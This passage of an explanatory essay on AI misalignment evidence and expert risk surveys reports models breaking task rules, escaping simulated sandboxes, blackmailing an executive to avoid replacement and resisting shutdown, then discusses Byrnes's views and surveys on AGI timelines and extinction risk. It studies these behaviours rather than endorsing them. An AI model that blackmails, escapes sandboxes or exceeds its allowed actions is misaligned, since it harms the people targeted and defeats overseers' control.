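Cheating is a milder and much more common form of the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it exceeds the limits of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as minimum estimates because its monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions anyway.

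Models from the same company can behave very differently. Anthropic gave eight of its models tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 4.8 in 35%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, in none. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat often, though a model could also score low because it is good at recognising tests.

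### Obstacles, stories and enemies

A model that blackmails an executive may be removing an obstacle to its task, continuing a familiar story in which an AI turns on its makers, or acting on a settled view that humans are a threat. Any of these could produce the same blackmail email, so researchers have to look at which conditions make the behaviour appear or disappear.

Most of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with models removing obstacles to their tasks. Models resisted least when the task had been cancelled, and they broke into computers while looking for the answer to an exercise.

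Anthropic favors the story explanation for the blackmail. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's statement that the original cause was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The success of the training on ethical advice is consistent with this, because it could have taught the model to play a better character, but a remedy can work without revealing the cause. A direct test would compare two models trained identically except that one saw no such stories. Even if the model copied its threat from fiction, the threat could harm the victim as much as any other. Imitation explains the break-ins less well, since the models kept working on a security exercise and didn't act out a rebellion.

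If a model had a settled view of humans as a threat, that view ought to appear across unrelated tasks, even when the prompt doesn't supply a danger. The model might also act against people before they had got in its way. None of these studies finds this behaviour. The closest is a 2026 test by Migliarini and colleagues, which *Existential Indifference* describes. A model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another, first in the role of the installed program and then in the role of its possible successor. If it invents drawbacks to switching only when it would be the one replaced, it is favouring itself, but even a strong bias of this kind would fall short of hostility to people.

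The absence of such a finding is only moderately reassuring, because in most of the tests researchers gave a model a task and then obstructed it. That method is poorly suited to detecting a goal that a model acquired in training and concealed. The argument from instrumental convergence also doesn't depend on a settled view, and some models already act, on a small scale, against people who are in the way of a task.

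### Do the results apply to brain-like AGI?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes calls the good behaviour of today's LLMs "no evidence either way" about how a brain-like AGI would behave. He says that expecting the two to behave alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. His reason is that LLMs learn mainly by imitation and a brain-like AGI wouldn't. If he is right, the blackmail and the break-ins aren't evidence about brain-like AGI either.

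Commenters reply that this description of LLMs is going out of date, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. One of them thinks it more likely than not that a good character, once trained into a model, will survive the later stages. Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning still adds little. He points to research in which it rarely led a model to an answer that the original model couldn't find within a thousand attempts. Finding the best of a thousand attempts is worth

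log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

of selection, while he credits the first stage of training with hundreds or thousands. That research dates from before the results of autumn 2026. It also measures ability, and a change in motives may need much less. Whether to obey a request to stop is a choice between two options, which is one bit.

There is already evidence that reinforcement learning can change an LLM's conduct a great deal. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's released models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. Training can also improve conduct. Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 extra exercises that rewarded respect for limits, including some in which the right response to an impossible task was to accept failure.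 Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version without the extra exercises, scored 4.1.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that more training on human feedback made models more likely to say they would avoid shutdown. It also cautions that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't show that a model is motivated by self-preservation.

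The lesson that bad rewards produce bad behavior probably carries over to brain-like AGI, and Byrnes would readily agree. The low rates of resistance in the best LLMs are weaker evidence of how brain-like AGI would behave, because those models were first trained on human writing.

An experiment could test how much starting from human writing affects whether an agent resists being shut down. Researchers would train three groups of agents to the same level of skill in a simulated workplace, where an overseer sometimes switches an agent off before it finishes its work. One group would learn from rewards and planning alone, with no human writing. The other two would be LLMs, one with a little reinforcement learning and one with a great deal. All would earn rewards only for finished work. The researchers would then give each agent a way to prevent the shutdown that was not available in training,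 and count how many agents in each group used it.

Byrnes's theory predicts that the agents trained without human writing would resist and that the LLMs given little reinforcement learning would mostly comply. If LLMs given much more reinforcement learning behaved like the agents trained without human writing, tests on those LLMs would be a fair guide to brain-like AGI. If they still complied, the human writing in their training would be the reason, and the reassuring results would not carry over to brain-like AGI. If the agents trained without human writing also complied, Byrnes's prediction would have failed, at least for agents of that ability.

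The difficult part is making the groups of agents equally skilled. An agent may comply only because it can't work out how to resist, and outside games, agents that learn without human writing are still far weaker than LLMs. For now, the workplace would have to be simple enough for even the weakest group to understand what the off-switch does.

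## How seriously researchers take these scenarios

No experiment can yet show how a superintelligence would behave, so people often turn to surveys of expert opinion. Researchers can believe that superintelligence is possible without thinking it is near, and can believe both without thinking it would turn on people, so their view on one of these points is a poor guide to their views on the others.

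### Whether it is possible, and by which route

Outright disbelief in human-level AI seems to have become rare. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that result alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of the 549 people they contacted answered. Only 4% thought there would never be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Doing most jobs is an easier target than simulating every aspect of intelligence, so opinion probably shifted less than these figures suggest.

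Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen after such a machine existed. The median answer gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years, and a 10% chance within two. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023 and got medians of 60% and 10% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Most of these experts therefore think superintelligence is likely eventually, but few expect the two-year takeoff that Steven Byrnes predicts.

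No survey seems to have asked whether brain science will lead to superintelligence, but two older ones asked about human-level AI. One of them, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), asked people at a conference how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected a brain emulation, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 something completely artificial. With so few answers, this result is not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

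Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any number of approaches from a list. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and algorithms from computational neuroscience got 42%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced today's LLMs, each got between 36% and 40%. Whole-brain emulation was picked by 46% of people who had attended conferences on AGI, but by none of the most-cited AI researchers. These answers date from before deep learning took over the field, and they show how little even specialists could tell about which approach would work.

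More recent evidence is indirect. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. The Decoder reports that the 24 researchers on the accompanying panel named continual learning and episodic memory among the missing abilities, as NeuroAI researchers do. But researchers can doubt that scale is enough without looking to the brain for the answer. The survey's closest question on this was about AI with a body, and 80% of those who answered thought it helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy (AAAI, 2025). Only 31% of respondents chose to answer that part, and the question didn't ask about neuroscience separately.

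People who work on AI safety seem to expect much less from brain-inspired AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that "probably >95%" of them see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many would agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways first, but that they answer every other question as though no change were coming. His figure may therefore describe a working assumption more than a firm belief. That would help explain why it differs so much from the AAAI result, which also came from a different group of people.

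*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. The respondents were 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 people who had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference (7.3%). Asked how likely it was that someone could in theory build a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain, they gave a median answer of about 40%. The median was 41% for recovering at least some long-term memories from such a brain, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median.

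The median neuroscientist expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The date for humans is more than 75 years later than Max Schons's optimistic estimate. The low response rates could easily have biased the results, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation concerned with preserving bodies and brains. But if enthusiasts had dominated the replies, the date for humans would probably have been much earlier.

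### How near it is

Surveys have used different definitions of human-level AI, and the dates vary accordingly.

| Survey | Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
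| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | More than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on an outside panel | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

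The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and is conditional on the milestone arriving this century. The institute also asked superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and their median answer was 2047.

The two rows for 2023 are hard to reconcile. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from how they asked, not who answered. Another change of wording also had a large effect. The answer was 17 years when they asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, but the answers implied 34 years when they named some years and asked for the chance by each.

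Forecasts also shift with the news. The date researchers predicted moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom remark that people tend to predict human-level AI about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked. Their own survey gave 27 years, and the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel each gave 24.

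In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. A mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in three. The survey specified that the AI should work without further human input, so the proof doesn't strictly count, but a model working alone did produce the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. A miss this large is a good reason not to rely on the survey's 2047 estimate, though it doesn't prove that the same people were wrong about wiring a house, which they put 17 years away. The 2026 panel also gave its answers before the autumn's proofs.

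People inside AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that 91% of the staff who replied to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and know more about how quickly they improve. They also chose to work there, and their jobs and often their savings depend on rapid progress.

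### The chance of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied, and each respondent could claim $50. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

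| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

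Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so the second median should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from 2023, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. In the same research, the median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but some of them may also write 5% when they mean "unlikely".

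Researchers can give the same answer while holding quite different beliefs. Suppose one gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Another is sure it will arrive and gives disaster a 5% chance. Both will answer 5%, but the first should worry far more on learning that superintelligence is close. A further question, which nearly everyone answered, avoids this problem by assuming that machines can already do every task better than people. The median chance given to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. And 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

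None of these questions is specifically about whether AI would come to treat people as a threat. The first and third also cover terrorists who use AI to make a virus, and an AI that escapes control might harm people out of indifference. In the closest question, respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals, which could lead it to seek power, as Stuart Russell's coffee robot example shows.

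Some researchers worried about machines taking over human affairs long before LLMs. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question about this risk. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, repeated it in 2024 but still described the new results as "coming soon" in late 2025. The 2023 figures therefore remain the best of their kind, although they were collected before the break-ins and proofs of 2026.

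### Who answers

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, answering a question adapted from the first one in the table above. The 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Groups also differed within Müller and Bostrom's survey, where people from the AGI conferences gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, the most-cited researchers 8%, and members of the Greek association for AI 6%.

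People who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety and to attend talks about it, so high figures from these groups are a poor guide to how other people view the evidence. People in these groups may also know more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. To find out which, researchers would have to teach the ideas to a random half of a group of experts and then compare how concerned the two halves are.

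Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the AI Impacts survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on such threats, paid for the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't account for that figure.

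This leaves the 85% who never replied. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that about a tenth of them might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it was so many. Suppose they all would have answered 0%, and that the rest of the non-respondents think like the people who replied. The sceptics would make up 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would sit at this point in the replies:

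(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 ≈ 45%

Grace reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%. But if half of the non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, the true median would be the survey's 13th percentile, far below the headline figure. Respondents and non-respondents seem unlikely to differ that much, since so few people dropped out after seeing the questions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that ordinary AI researchers take the risk seriously. It is much weaker evidence about how large the risk is, because they have no special skill at forecasting and the wording alone can double their answer.

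### Named researchers, from most to least worried

Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the pessimistic end of the debate. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states what they expect to happen if someone builds a superintelligence, but not when someone will build one.

Byrnes is nearly as pessimistic. The summary of Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) puts his "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI brings catastrophe, at 90%. He is baffled that so many reasonable people say 50% or less. Yet he feels less urgency than many of them because he doesn't expect LLMs to reach superintelligence.

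Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In 2025 he thought AGI was probably 5 to 20 years away, which is close to Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years for superintelligence. They disagree mainly about what such a machine would do and whether anyone could give it decent motives in time.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is also among the more worried researchers. Grace and colleagues list him among their survey respondents but published the answers anonymously. He has since signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

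Demis Hassabis expects AGI sooner than Hinton or Byrnes does. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years. He runs one of the companies trying to build AGI, though he has publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction. His position makes sense only if he thinks the danger is manageable or that others would build AGI less carefully.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the risk of catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and on that view an exact percentage would be false precision.

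LeCun, at the other end, has "zero concerns" about human extinction. He accepts the first belief, since he expects machines to eventually become more intelligent than people, but he doubts that the second is true of LLMs and rejects the third.

These people have read one another's arguments and have access to much the same public evidence, but their estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. An average of these estimates would not measure anything. Most of these people also have something at stake. Hassabis and LeCun run AI companies, Yudkowsky is selling a book, and Byrnes and Narayanan have built reputations on opposite answers.

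### Public statements and company staff

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It included no proposal for a particular law or limit, so people who disagreed about many other issues could support it.

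In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside politicians and celebrities, but Hassabis and the other heads of leading AI companies did not. Signing this statement is stronger evidence of concern, because it means opposing something that companies are spending heavily to achieve. Even so, a signatory might fear unemployment or a concentration of power more than a hostile machine.

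The November 2026 statement called one company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* lists Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker among the signatories. Signing did not necessarily mean expecting an AI takeover. Pinker has argued for years that fear of hostile AI rests on a confusion, and some other signatories favour faster AI development.

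Less than a week later, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees of the two firms no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

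A news report can't show what proportion of staff hold such views, and a model can be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. But these employees have seen the systems in question, unlike almost everyone who answered the surveys. Most of them would also lose money if their company stopped selling its best models. A demand to stop training is hard to explain as advertising, even though an AI company can benefit from talk of how dangerously powerful its models are.
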